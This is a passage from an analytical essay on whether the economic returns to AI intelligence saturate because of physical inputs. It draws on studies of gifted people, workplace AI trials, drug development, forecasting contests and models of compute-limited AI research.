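A tax on AI would be hard to design because the same server may both replace workers, which tends to lower wages, and add computing power to tasks already automated, which tends to raise them. Kording and Marinescu consider a subsidy for physical investment easier to target.

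They also raise the possibility of taxing virtual substitutes for in-person services during automation. Of the proposals, this one depends most on σ, whose value is uncertain. The tax would protect wages for some years but reduce output immediately, and if it became permanent, it could hold wages below what they would otherwise reach. It would also make video lessons more expensive for children who have no good teacher nearby.

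Other proposals deal with lost income directly. Kording and Marinescu mention wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a worse-paid job. In *Resilient by Design* (2025), Marinescu combines it with longer unemployment benefits and retraining in a program called AI Adjustment Insurance. She also proposes a Digital Dividend, a small cash payment to everyone, funded by a tax on the digital sector. The government could increase the payment if jobs became scarce across the economy. According to the podcast High Variance, Marinescu sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

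The insurance is more suitable if displaced workers soon find other jobs, and the dividend is more suitable if they don't. Neither policy depends on knowing σ in advance, so both are easier to defend on present evidence than a policy meant to change σ.

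## Evidence from people and workplaces

Nobody has measured σ between intelligence and physical inputs, so the case for a low σ depends on indirect evidence that returns to intelligence fall. Kording and Marinescu cite falling research productivity, the modest effect of computers on growth, and studies of very intelligent people and of workers who use AI. A small return to intelligence supports saturation only if physical inputs limited it. Weak motivation, bad luck or workers not using the AI tools they were given could also produce a small return.

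### Terman's gifted children

In the early 1920s the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 children with very high IQs, most of them in California. Kording and Marinescu quote his later remark that intellect and achievement are "far from perfectly correlated", which comes from a comparison in *The Gifted Child Grows Up* (Terman 1947). Three judges read the records of 730 men from the study and chose the 150 most successful and 150 least successful. They judged success mainly by how far a man had used his intelligence and gave little weight to pay, but in 1940 the more successful group still earned about 2.7 times as much on average ($387 a month against $144).

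The groups differed much less in intelligence than in pay. The last column of the table shows the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

| Measure | Most successful | Least successful | Gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood IQ | 155.0 | 150.0 | 0.4 |
| Adult intelligence test | 112.4 | 94.1 | 0.6 |
| Perseverance (lower is better) | 3.1 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
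| Working toward definite goals (lower is better) | 3.9 | 5.5 | 1.1 |

Parents gave the ratings for perseverance and goals in 1940, when they knew how their sons had turned out, so they may have rated successful sons higher because of their success. But parents and teachers had already noticed personality differences in 1922. Terman concluded that the groups differed most in their drive to achieve and in social adjustment. Family background differed too, and the successful men's fathers were more than three times as likely to have finished college.

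None of this shows that returns to intelligence diminish. A weak correlation means that other things also matter, not that later points of IQ add less than earlier ones. Suppose each point added $2 a month to everyone's pay, and luck added or removed $200. The correlation between IQ and pay would be weak, even though every point of IQ added the same amount.

The comparison also leaves out everyone with an ordinary IQ. In 1944, 45 percent of Terman's men earned $5,000 or more, compared with 7 percent of employed American men. Some of that advantage came from their families. Terman himself may have added to it, since he wrote recommendation letters for many of his subjects, according to the Templeton Foundation's *Gifts That Keep on Giving*.

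One man's record hints that a lack of physical inputs had limited what his intelligence could earn. He had trained as an engineer and struggled to find work before 1941, then got a job in a war plant and was soon earning $5,000 a year. His intelligence had presumably not changed, but he now had a factory to apply it to. The case proves little, because wartime employers were also short of engineers, but it fits the saturation argument better than any of the averages do.

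Kording and Marinescu add that Terman's team tested and rejected two future Nobel laureates, the physicists William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, because their IQs were too low. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman*, simulated selecting children from 168,000 candidates. They found that Terman was unlikely to pick any future laureate, mostly because Nobel Prizes are rare and his cutoff was high. Missing two is therefore weak evidence that a higher IQ would not have helped.

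### Top earners in Sweden and Finland

Kording and Marinescu also cite a far larger study, *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), which compared the pay of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then leveled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of about 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

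This pattern can appear without saturation, because the study measured how able high earners are, not how much output rises with ability. Suppose each extra point of ability adds €1,000 a year to everyone's pay, and a lottery gives one person in a hundred another €1 million. The top 1 percent of earners would be the lottery winners, who would be of average ability, even though the return to ability was the same at every level.

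Keuschnigg and colleagues predicted the plateau from theories in which family background and early advantages that build on themselves matter more at the top than ability does. In a 2023 summary, the University of Amsterdam adds luck to the explanation and notes that the data cover only Swedish men and only cognitive skills. The proposed causes do not include a shortage of machines, materials or time.

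The plateau may also be peculiar to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with similar military tests and tax records for Finnish men, using earnings from age 35 to 45 as the Swedish study did. The results for the two countries are almost the same below the top tenth of earners. In Finland, though, average ability keeps rising with earnings all the way to the top, and rises faster there.

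| Position among Finnish earners | Average percentile on the cognitive test |
|---|---|
| 80th percentile | about 60 |
| 90th percentile | about 68 |
| Top percentile | about 80 |

Terviö also calculated average earnings at each level of ability. Earnings rose almost in a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability, and a little more steeply after that. He calls the note very preliminary and could not explain why the countries differ. Swedish and Finnish accountants may separate wages from capital income differently, which would matter most for the rich, or future top earners in Sweden may have tried less hard on the test.

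He also mentions Finnish data on patents, which measure what someone produced better than salaries do. About 7 percent of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test had filed patents, compared with less than 1 percent of men below the median.

### Differences within the top 1 percent

Psychologists have tested whether ability stops mattering above some threshold. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports on more than 2,300 Americans who scored in the top 1 percent on a college entrance test at age 13 or younger. The researchers split them into quarters by score and compared their careers more than 25 years later. The top quarter had earned more doctorates and patents than the bottom quarter, published more, and were more likely to have an income in the national top 5 percent.

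*Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence*, from RIOT IQ, a company that sells intelligence tests, reports odds ratios between the top and bottom quarters of 3.56 for a doctorate, 3.01 for a patent and 2.31 for a high income. An odds ratio of 3.01 means that if 2 percent of the bottom quarter had patents, about 6 percent of the top quarter did.

Lubinski and Benbow argue that earlier researchers found a threshold because their methods could not have detected benefits from ability above it. Most tests are too easy to separate people within the top 1 percent, who span more than a third of the whole range of ability. Terman's intelligence measures would have separated them poorly, and the Swedish study used a nine-point scale whose top score covers everyone from about the 96th percentile upward. A study also needs a large sample, outcomes that few people achieve,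 and enough years for careers to develop.

In four representative cohorts from the United States and Britain, with 48,558 members in all, ability in youth had either a roughly linear relationship with later education, work and health or almost none. Allowing for a curve increased the variance explained by about 0.1 percentage points on average. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviews the separate claim that intelligence stops helping creativity above a certain level and finds little consistent support for it. Several of the supporting studies were small, and those that found a threshold placed it at different levels.

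### Why pay is a poor test

On balance, the evidence on individuals does not show that returns to intelligence fall within the human range. But it does not refute saturation either, because nobody in these studies held physical inputs fixed. A brilliant chemist usually gets a better laboratory than an average one, and a brilliant manager gets a larger factory. The measured return to ability then has two parts:

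measured return = direct gain from intelligence + (gain from physical input × extra physical input that intelligence attracts)

Saturation concerns only the effect of added intelligence when physical inputs are fixed. In the production function from the mathematics section, with σ at 0.5, equal weights and one unit of physical input, doubling intelligence from 10 to 20 raises output by only 5 percent, from 1.82 to 1.90. If the more intelligent person also gets twice the equipment, output doubles. A researcher who saw only the two people's output would find no sign of a ceiling, although each person was close to the maximum their equipment allowed.

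Pay is also an imperfect measure of output. When people compete for a prize or a market, a slight advantage can bring a large income, so pay may keep rising after output has leveled off. A judge or professor on a fixed salary scale may produce much more than a colleague for the same pay. A top executive's income depends on the company's value as well as on the executive's work.

A better test would give people of different ability identical equipment and count what they made. We would learn little about AI even from that test, because human ability covers a narrow range. In the previous calculations, doubling intelligence had much the same effect on output whether the ceiling was 2 or 512 times present output, and the difference between a good engineer and an excellent one may be smaller than a doubling.

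### AI in trials and in whole workplaces

Studies of AI at work come closer to the claim's condition of fixed physical inputs, because AI adds intelligence to jobs without, at first, adding equipment. Kording and Marinescu contrast large gains in trials of particular tasks (15 to 56 percent) with small gains across the economy.

The highest figure comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), in which Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server. Those with an AI assistant took 71 minutes on average, 56 percent less than the 161 minutes the others took. The lowest comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents. With AI suggestions, the agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour. The gap between the two results is much wider than it looks, because taking 56 percent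 less time means doing 2.3 times as much in an hour.

The support agents' results also resemble saturation. Beginners gained about 30 percent, while the most skilled agents gained little. The best agents may already have been resolving customers' problems almost as fast as anyone could. But the AI had learned from past conversations and tended to pass on the best agents' habits, so those agents may have had nothing to learn from it. Trying a more capable AI would distinguish these explanations, since it could help the best agents only if they were not already at a limit.

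Broader studies found much smaller gains. In a national survey of American adults in 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that users of generative AI reported saving 5.4 percent of their working time, which came to 1.4 percent across all workers. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records. Users saved about 3 percent of their time on average. Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations studied, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent.

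The trials and the surveys can both be right without any fall in the return to intelligence, because they average over different amounts of work:

share of all working time saved = users' share of working time × share of their work done with AI × time saved on that work

The American figures imply that users do about 26 percent of all work (1.4 ÷ 5.4). If AI cuts the time for a task by 40 percent, which is within the range of the trials, then users need it for only 13.5 percent of their work to save 5.4 percent overall:

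26% × 13.5% × 40% ≈ 1.4%

By Amdahl's law, even if better AI made that 13.5 percent of the work instantaneous, users would get through their work only 1.16 times as fast. Whether that limit can rise depends on why the other 86.5 percent got no help. If that work consists of lifting, driving and sitting with patients, Kording and Marinescu are right about the cause, but if it consists of reports and spreadsheets that people have not yet thought of giving to AI, the limit will rise as their habits change.

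### What has changed since 2024

Humlum and Vestergaard have kept following the Danish workers since those surveys. A revised version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* rules out effects on earnings and hours larger than 2 percent two years after adoption. The result holds for intensive users, early adopters, workers who report large benefits, and workplaces that invested heavily. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard find that most employers in the exposed occupations now have chatbot initiatives and that new AI-related tasks are widespread, but they still find no effect on earnings or hours.

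AI may still add to output without changing hours or pay. A Danish worker who saves 3 percent of the standard 37-hour week gains about 67 minutes. She might use the time to write a better report, answer more email or take a longer break. None of these would change her contracted hours, and her employer has little reason to raise her pay for any of them. Humlum and Vestergaard partly attribute their 2025 results to weak links between productivity and wages.

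Physical limits don't explain the results especially well either. Humlum and Vestergaard chose occupations where chatbots seemed likely to be useful, including software development, journalism, accounting and teaching. Teaching has a large physical component in Kording and Marinescu's sense, but most of the others have little. If physical inputs were the main constraint, the effects should be noticeably larger for programmers than for teachers. The records show no effect for either group, so pay and hours may be insensitive measures, or something else may be holding back the gains.

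### Four explanations for small gains

There are at least four reasons why AI might have added little so far, and they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| People have been slow to adopt AI | Committed users already gain a lot, and the average rises as others join them |
| Firms need years to reorganize | Gains grow long after adoption, and come first at firms that redesign their work |
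| The AI was too weak | The same users gain much more when they get a better model |
| Physical inputs are the limit | Gains are smallest in the most physical jobs, and better models add little until the physical inputs grow |

Slow adoption explains part of the low American average, since people who did not use AI did about three-quarters of the work. It cannot explain the Danish results on its own, because early adopters and intensive users earned no more than anyone else.

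In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how American factories didn't get the full benefit of electricity until about four decades after the first central power stations opened. At first, owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and engineers could arrange the factory around the flow of work. The Danish data show workers changing tasks and switching occupations, which may be the beginning of a similar reorganization.

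David's example also shows that this explanation is hard to separate from physical limits. Electric factories needed new buildings, so reorganization took a long time partly because physical inputs change slowly. A firm that has to redesign its warehouse before AI can run it faces both obstacles.

The weak-model explanation has become easier to test. The chatbots in the early surveys mostly answered questions one at a time, while the agents that wrote Amazon's chip programs in 2026 tried, tested and revised their own work over hundreds of steps. If workers switch from chatbots to agents in the same jobs and their gains barely change, weak models were not the main problem.

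Kording and Marinescu also cite a 2025 report in which only 5 percent of firms had successfully introduced custom AI tools, compared with 40 percent for general-purpose tools. They suggest that this difficulty may be another sign of saturation. That inference seems weak, because a firm whose AI project fails has not added intelligence to its work, so its failure is not evidence about the return to added intelligence.

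### AI use in physical jobs

Records of how people use AI offer a rough check on how much physical work matters. Kording and Marinescu cite two 2025 studies of conversations with AI, one using Anthropic's Claude and the other Microsoft's Copilot. Both found that AI was less used, or less applicable, in physical jobs such as moving goods, preparing food and supporting health-care staff. In the Claude study, by Handa and colleagues, computing jobs accounted for about 37 percent of conversations, although only about 3 percent of American workers have such jobs.

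Almost any account of AI, including the saturation claim, would lead us to expect this pattern, because chatbots can't do physical tasks such as carrying trays, and waiters don't work at computers. Low use shows that a job offers few opportunities to use AI, whereas saturation is about how quickly the benefit shrinks once AI is in use. A trucking firm might use AI only to plan routes and gain a great deal from it, yet still appear near the bottom of the usage figures. Programmers may have thousands of conversations with AI, but the last few hundred may add hardly anything.

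It would be more useful to compare people who use AI equally often in jobs that involve different amounts of physical work. If physical limits reduce the returns to added intelligence, a building inspector who consults AI all day should gain less from a better model than a tax adviser who does the same. The inspector should also gain more than the adviser from a second vehicle or an assistant on site.

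### An experiment that could measure the sign

A company could test whether intelligence and physical inputs are complements without defining a unit of intelligence. Suppose a repair firm randomly divides its teams into four groups. One group gets a better AI planner, one gets extra vans and tools, one gets both, and one gets neither. If the inputs are complements in the CES sense, output in the group with both will grow by a larger factor than the other two groups' growth factors multiplied together. The next table shows this for a doubling of each input, starting from equal amounts and equal weights.

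| σ | Output with more intelligence | Output with more physical input | The two multiplied | Output with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 2.12 | 2.00 |

When σ is 0.5, the combination exceeds the product by about 12 percent, which a large firm could probably detect. When σ is 0.9, the difference is only about 1.3 percent and would be easy to miss among the ordinary variation between teams. The experiment would therefore be better at showing that a low ceiling exists than at ruling out a high one. It would also have to run long enough for the teams to learn to use the planner, but end before they used it to redesign the vans.

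## Scientific research limited by experiments and data

A laboratory needs equipment and materials as well as ideas, so it may still have to wait for them if AI supplies only ideas. Jones models how much faster such a laboratory could work when people do some research tasks and machines do the others. He counts microscopes and particle accelerators as machines along with AI. In his model, progress depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how much a slow task holds up the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures the strength of these bottlenecks, and Jones sets it at 0.5 in his main examples.

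The fixed-budget formula from the mathematics section applies here in a slightly more general form:

greatest speedup = (share of present budget spent on tasks AI does not improve)^(−1/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is −2. About two-thirds of research spending goes to labor, and the other third goes to machines, buildings and materials, which the table calls machine tasks.

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | Budget share of all other tasks | Greatest speedup |
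|---|---|---|
| Half of machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

The top row describes a field where AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need something like a telescope or a centrifuge. A 44 percent speedup would still matter a lot. Jones points out that productivity growth of 2.6 percent a year instead of 1.8 would raise living standards about 50-fold over 150 years. At 1.8 percent, they would rise about 15-fold.

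The limits in the bottom rows are on the high side, because they are calculated as if the telescopes were infinitely productive too. If half of machine spending stays on equipment that AI cannot improve, the limit rises to about 18 instead of 225 when AI takes over 90 percent of human tasks, and to only 36 when it takes over all of them.

In this model, the range of tasks machines can do matters more than how well they do them. Suppose machines now do half of all research tasks for a third of the budget. Research would go 2.25 times as fast if they became infinitely productive at those tasks but took on no new ones, or if they took over every human task without becoming more productive. For a tenfold speedup, which is Jones's definition of transformative AI, machines must take over at least about half of the human tasks, no matter how productive they are. If they take over 60 percent of those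 tasks, they need to be about 100 times as productive as now. At 80 percent, they need to be only about 10 times as productive.

All these numbers are sensitive to σ. In Jones's case with weaker bottlenecks, σ is two-thirds and the exponent is −3, so the limits of 2.25 and 225 become 3.4 and 3,375. His main evidence for 0.5 is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated σ separately for hundreds of fields of science and technology. It was below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median one. But the study compared teams with different members, so it measured how well a strong colleague makes up for a weak one, which may be quite different from how well AI makes up for missing lab equipment.

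Jones also points out that his computer can invert the matrix for one large regression in a minute, a task that would take him a lifetime by hand, but that progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much. Something else must have limited that progress, possibly the difficulty of the remaining questions rather than a shortage of any input.

### Mathematics and drug development

Jones expects AI to speed up research enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics, but only modestly where experiments make up much of the work. Mathematics in 2026 fits his expectation. The economist Noah Smith describes in his newsletter Noahpinion how an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when one set of polynomials can undo another. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's model Claude announced a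 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) also lists a proof of a more general version that people produced without AI and announced the same day.

Checking these results did not require waiting for a cell to divide or a patient to recover. People may still limit progress if the goal is to understand mathematics as well as to settle its questions. Smith expects mathematicians will still have to choose the problems and make sense of the answers, and their reading speed is limited.

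A new drug has to pass tests in cells and animals, then usually three phases of trials in people. BIO, an American biotechnology trade association, published average times and success rates for 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | Main question | Average time (years) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | 3.6 | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Does it work in a large group? | 3.3 | 58% |
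| Regulatory review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 1.3 | 91% |
| All stages | | 10.5 | 8% |

AI could help by choosing better drugs to test, but the maximum gain depends on which trial phase is the bottleneck. Each approval now requires about 12.7 drugs in phase 1, 6.6 in phase 2 and 1.9 in phase 3. If AI chose only drugs that worked, each approval would require one drug in each phase. Regulators could then approve nearly 13 times as many drugs if phase 1 places were the bottleneck, but only 1.9 times as many if phase 3 patients were. No single drug would reach patients sooner in either case.

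Early results hint that AI chooses better drugs. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of such drugs had succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, about 40 percent succeeded, but only ten drugs were counted, and ten drugs with the ordinary success rate would do that well by luck about a third of the time. A drug's safety depends largely on its chemistry, which AI can learn from existing data. Whether it helps patients depends on how the disease works, which researchers often find out only by running the trial.

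Rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs that Insilico Medicine developed with AI, has taken longer to test in people than it took to design. The company went from a biological target to a candidate drug in about 18 months. It began human trials in 2021 and published the results of a 12-week phase 2 trial of 71 patients in mid-2025. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. These results are encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people.

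In December 2025 Takeda reported phase 3 success for zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists designed with the help of simulation and machine learning. Earlier that year Recursion abandoned REC-994, one of the first drugs from its AI platform, when longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

### Amodei's limits and the ways around them

Amodei, who worked in biology before he turned to AI, lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve.

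| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have more theories than their data can choose between |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict three orbiting bodies far ahead |
| Constraints from humans | The law sets requirements for clinical trials |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

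Some of these limits can be relaxed. A bigger particle accelerator can supply missing data, and a legislature can change the rules for clinical trials, though it may have good reasons not to. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute), argues that experiments on people have social costs, and that societies probably should not let AI developers scale them up rapidly.

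Amodei bases his case that intelligence can get around such limits on discoveries like the gene-editing method CRISPR. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

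He gives several reasons to think talent is the scarce input. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. Many of the projects had little money. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries are independent, so researchers could pursue them in parallel.

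The CRISPR example is persuasive but benefits from hindsight. In the 1980s, CRISPR was one of many bacterial oddities, and a cleverer biologist would still have had to test many that led nowhere. Repeated success is also weak evidence about the effect of talent alone, because successful scientists get better laboratories.

Amodei's argument about clinical trials is stronger. He says much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work, and the statistics support him. For a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of proof, a common approximation is:

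patients needed in each group ≈ 16 × (spread of outcomes ÷ effect of the drug)²

A trial needs 400 people in each group if the drug's effect is a fifth of the natural spread between patients, but only 25 if it is four-fifths. More effective drugs would therefore allow smaller trials, on top of the gain from testing fewer failures.

Safety testing also sets a minimum trial size. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients, however well the drug works. Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, but those trials enrolled tens of thousands of people and produced results quickly because the virus was spreading fast. A trial of a drug against aging would take years unless researchers found an early sign of aging that they could measure reliably. Amodei thinks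 such a measure may be what the field needs most.

He doubts that even powerful AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others:

project time = rounds of experiments × time per round

Five rounds of six-month experiments on mice take two and a half years. A better scientist might need only three rounds, which would save a year. More laboratories could test more ideas in each round, and perhaps save another round, but a round would still take six months.

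Some critics think Amodei gives these limits too much weight, and ask why AI would stop near the level of the "powerful AI" he describes. They argue that far more capable AI, with robots to run its experiments and vastly more energy and computers, could put more thought into each obstacle than humanity has ever put into anything. They doubt that anyone can be confident it would find no way around these obstacles. Amodei expects AI to help build stronger AI, but he thinks diminishing returns to intelligence will make the effect smaller than people imagine.

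The critics are right that today's obstacles may not be permanent, but much of their case depends on robots and power plants, which are also physical inputs and take time to build. Robots could run a thousand mouse experiments at once, but the mice would not age any faster. To shorten each round of experiments, AI would have to replace the mice, for example with a simulation that predicted the results accurately enough, and researchers would need experiments to check its accuracy.

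### When information is the fixed input

A forecaster or scientist can also run out of information. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many real tasks have a high "irreducible error", mistakes nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random. They think people are already close to that limit in some areas, including forecasting world events.

A standard way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If an event has a chance p, given everything anyone could know, and a forecaster says q, then on average:

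Brier score = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own error. If the true chance is 70 percent and she forecasts 60 percent, her average score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster with the same information would score 0.21, about 5 percent better.

New information can lower the limit. Suppose a new kind of poll showed that half of these events had a 95 percent chance and the other half 45 percent. The irreducible error would fall from 0.21 to about 0.15, a cut of 30 percent, which is several times the reduction that perfect reasoning could achieve without the poll.

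Physics has been limited by experiments for decades. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but nobody could confirm that it existed until a large enough accelerator produced it in 2012. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, can replace months of laboratory work on a protein's structure, but only because it learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had already worked out over half a century.

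In chaotic systems, better measurement also has diminishing returns, because small errors grow exponentially:

useful forecast time = time for errors to double × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days and make it useless once they have grown 32-fold, the forecast lasts ten days. Measuring the starting conditions twice as accurately would add two days, and measuring them a thousand times as accurately would add about 20. The gain is smaller in the real atmosphere, where small errors grow faster than large ones, and meteorologists usually put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks.

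However, a system can seem chaotic simply because people don't understand it. Noahpinion suggests that some phenomena follow "cloud laws", regularities that are too complex for a person to grasp or explain but that AI can still use. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language with little success, and then AI models learned to write fluently from examples. If turbulence or the economy has similar regularities, some of the error that now seems irreducible can be reduced.

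François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his tests of machine intelligence, argues that intelligence itself has a limit. In posts from March 2026 that Noahpinion quotes, he calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an optimum. By this he means roughly how much skill a mind can get out of the information it has. He compares raising that ratio to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. He grants that machines process information faster and have better memory than people, but thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

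In the reaching experiment from the section on sport, Bayes's rule gives the best possible estimate from a blurred glimpse and past experience, and people came close to it. Research is harder to judge, because nobody can calculate the best theory that existing data would support. The Jacobian conjecture suggests that people can be far from the optimum, since disproving it took no new data and mathematicians had failed to do so for 87 years.

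### AI against the best human forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor made their argument testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten professionals in several tournaments. The scores below come from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). A negative score means the professionals did better.

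| Tournament | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four professionals each beat every individual AI system.

A second contest gives a similar result with weaker evidence. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. But the institute had to extrapolate from superforecaster predictions it last collected in 2024, a gap that Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes.

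ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current prediction market price for some questions. Dominus found in *The Copier Line* (2026) that no forecaster, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price by August, after he adjusted for the hundreds of forecasters being compared. Some of the apparent parity between humans and AI may therefore come from both staying close to the market price. Claims that AI has beaten superforecasters on old questions are even less trustworthy, because information about the outcome can leak into the test, as *AI Forecasting in 2026* explains.

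The prediction has held up to December 2026, but AI has closed nearly all of a large gap in about a year. A tie would occur at some point under either a real limit or steady improvement, and only later results can show which explanation is right. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicts a decisive answer within two years. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argued in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI is not near its ceiling, partly because it still fails at simple tasks such as reading some web pages.

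Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives about 70 percent odds that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best people. It also estimates the size of the gain by supposing that AI improves on people about as much as various earlier advances improved on what came before. By this estimate, if skilled forecasters gave a 50 percent chance to an event that then happened, the best possible AI would have given it between 54 and 62 percent. These rough guesses suggest that AI could forecast better than anyone and still often be wrong.

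Making forecasts cheaper may matter more than making them more accurate. When the blog's author asked an AI forecaster whether a project to halve the rate of colds would succeed by 2040, it took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. Its answer of 7 percent was within a human superforecaster's range. A charity that would never hire a team of experts could afford to ask hundreds of such questions, even if the answers had stopped getting more accurate.

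### Ideas that get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, contains the best-known measurements of falling research productivity. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years. Kording and Marinescu count these measurements as evidence of saturation.

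But no physical input stayed fixed over those decades. Chip companies bought far better machines as well as hiring more researchers. Progress can slow even when a laboratory has all the equipment it wants, simply because people found the easier ideas first. Jones keeps this effect separate from bottlenecks in his model. In a simplified form:

growth rate = constant × research input × (level already reached)^(−β)

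Research input combines people and machines, so a shortage of either lowers it. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as a field advances. Bloom and colleagues estimate it at about 3 for the whole economy and 0.2 for computer chips.

The value of β determines how long a burst of AI-driven progress would last. If AI permanently doubled research input, growth would return to its old rate after the level of technology had risen 26 percent with a β of 3, or 32-fold with a β of 0.2.

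A funder could test whether a field lacks equipment or its ideas are getting harder to find. It would give some laboratories more equipment and spend the same amount on extra staff for others. If equipment is the bottleneck, the first group should speed up much more. If ideas are harder to find, both groups should gain about equally, and both gains should fade as the field advances. A field can have both problems. Infinitely productive machines might then make research 2.25 times as fast at first, with the speedup shrinking as the easier discoveries ran out.

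## AI research limited by computing power

AI research differs from drug development because better AI systems can help researchers build the next ones. This feedback could keep progress accelerating even with no new chips, a possibility known as a software-only intelligence explosion. But AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If σ between thinking and computing power is low, each added AI researcher helps less than the one before, and the acceleration stalls. In this field, saturation therefore affects how capable AI becomes, as well as how much people can do with it.

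In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out when the acceleration would continue. They treat research effort as a CES function of two inputs, computing power for experiments and cognitive labor, which people or AI systems can supply. In the notation of the previous section, their model is:

growth rate of algorithm quality = constant × (research effort)^p × (quality already reached)^(−β)

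Algorithm quality is how much useful work the software does with a given amount of computing power. As before, β measures how much harder progress becomes as the field advances. The exponent p is at most 1 and is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work.

Whitfill and Wu suppose that AI becomes able to replace any human AI researcher while the stock of chips stays fixed. Doubling algorithm quality then doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. The last column of the table shows the long-run outcome if p is 1 and β is 0.25. The middle row also assumes that labor gets half of research spending.

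| σ | Condition for an explosion | Growth rate after algorithms improve 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | β is negative | half as high |
| 1 | p × labor's share of spending is greater than β | twice as high |
| Above 1 | p is greater than β | 8 times as high |

When σ is above 1, thinking can replace experiments, so research effort eventually grows in step with the number of AI researchers. An explosion then requires only that the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. When σ is 1, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 41 percent if labor's share is half, so an explosion requires the difficulty of finding ideas to grow more slowly.

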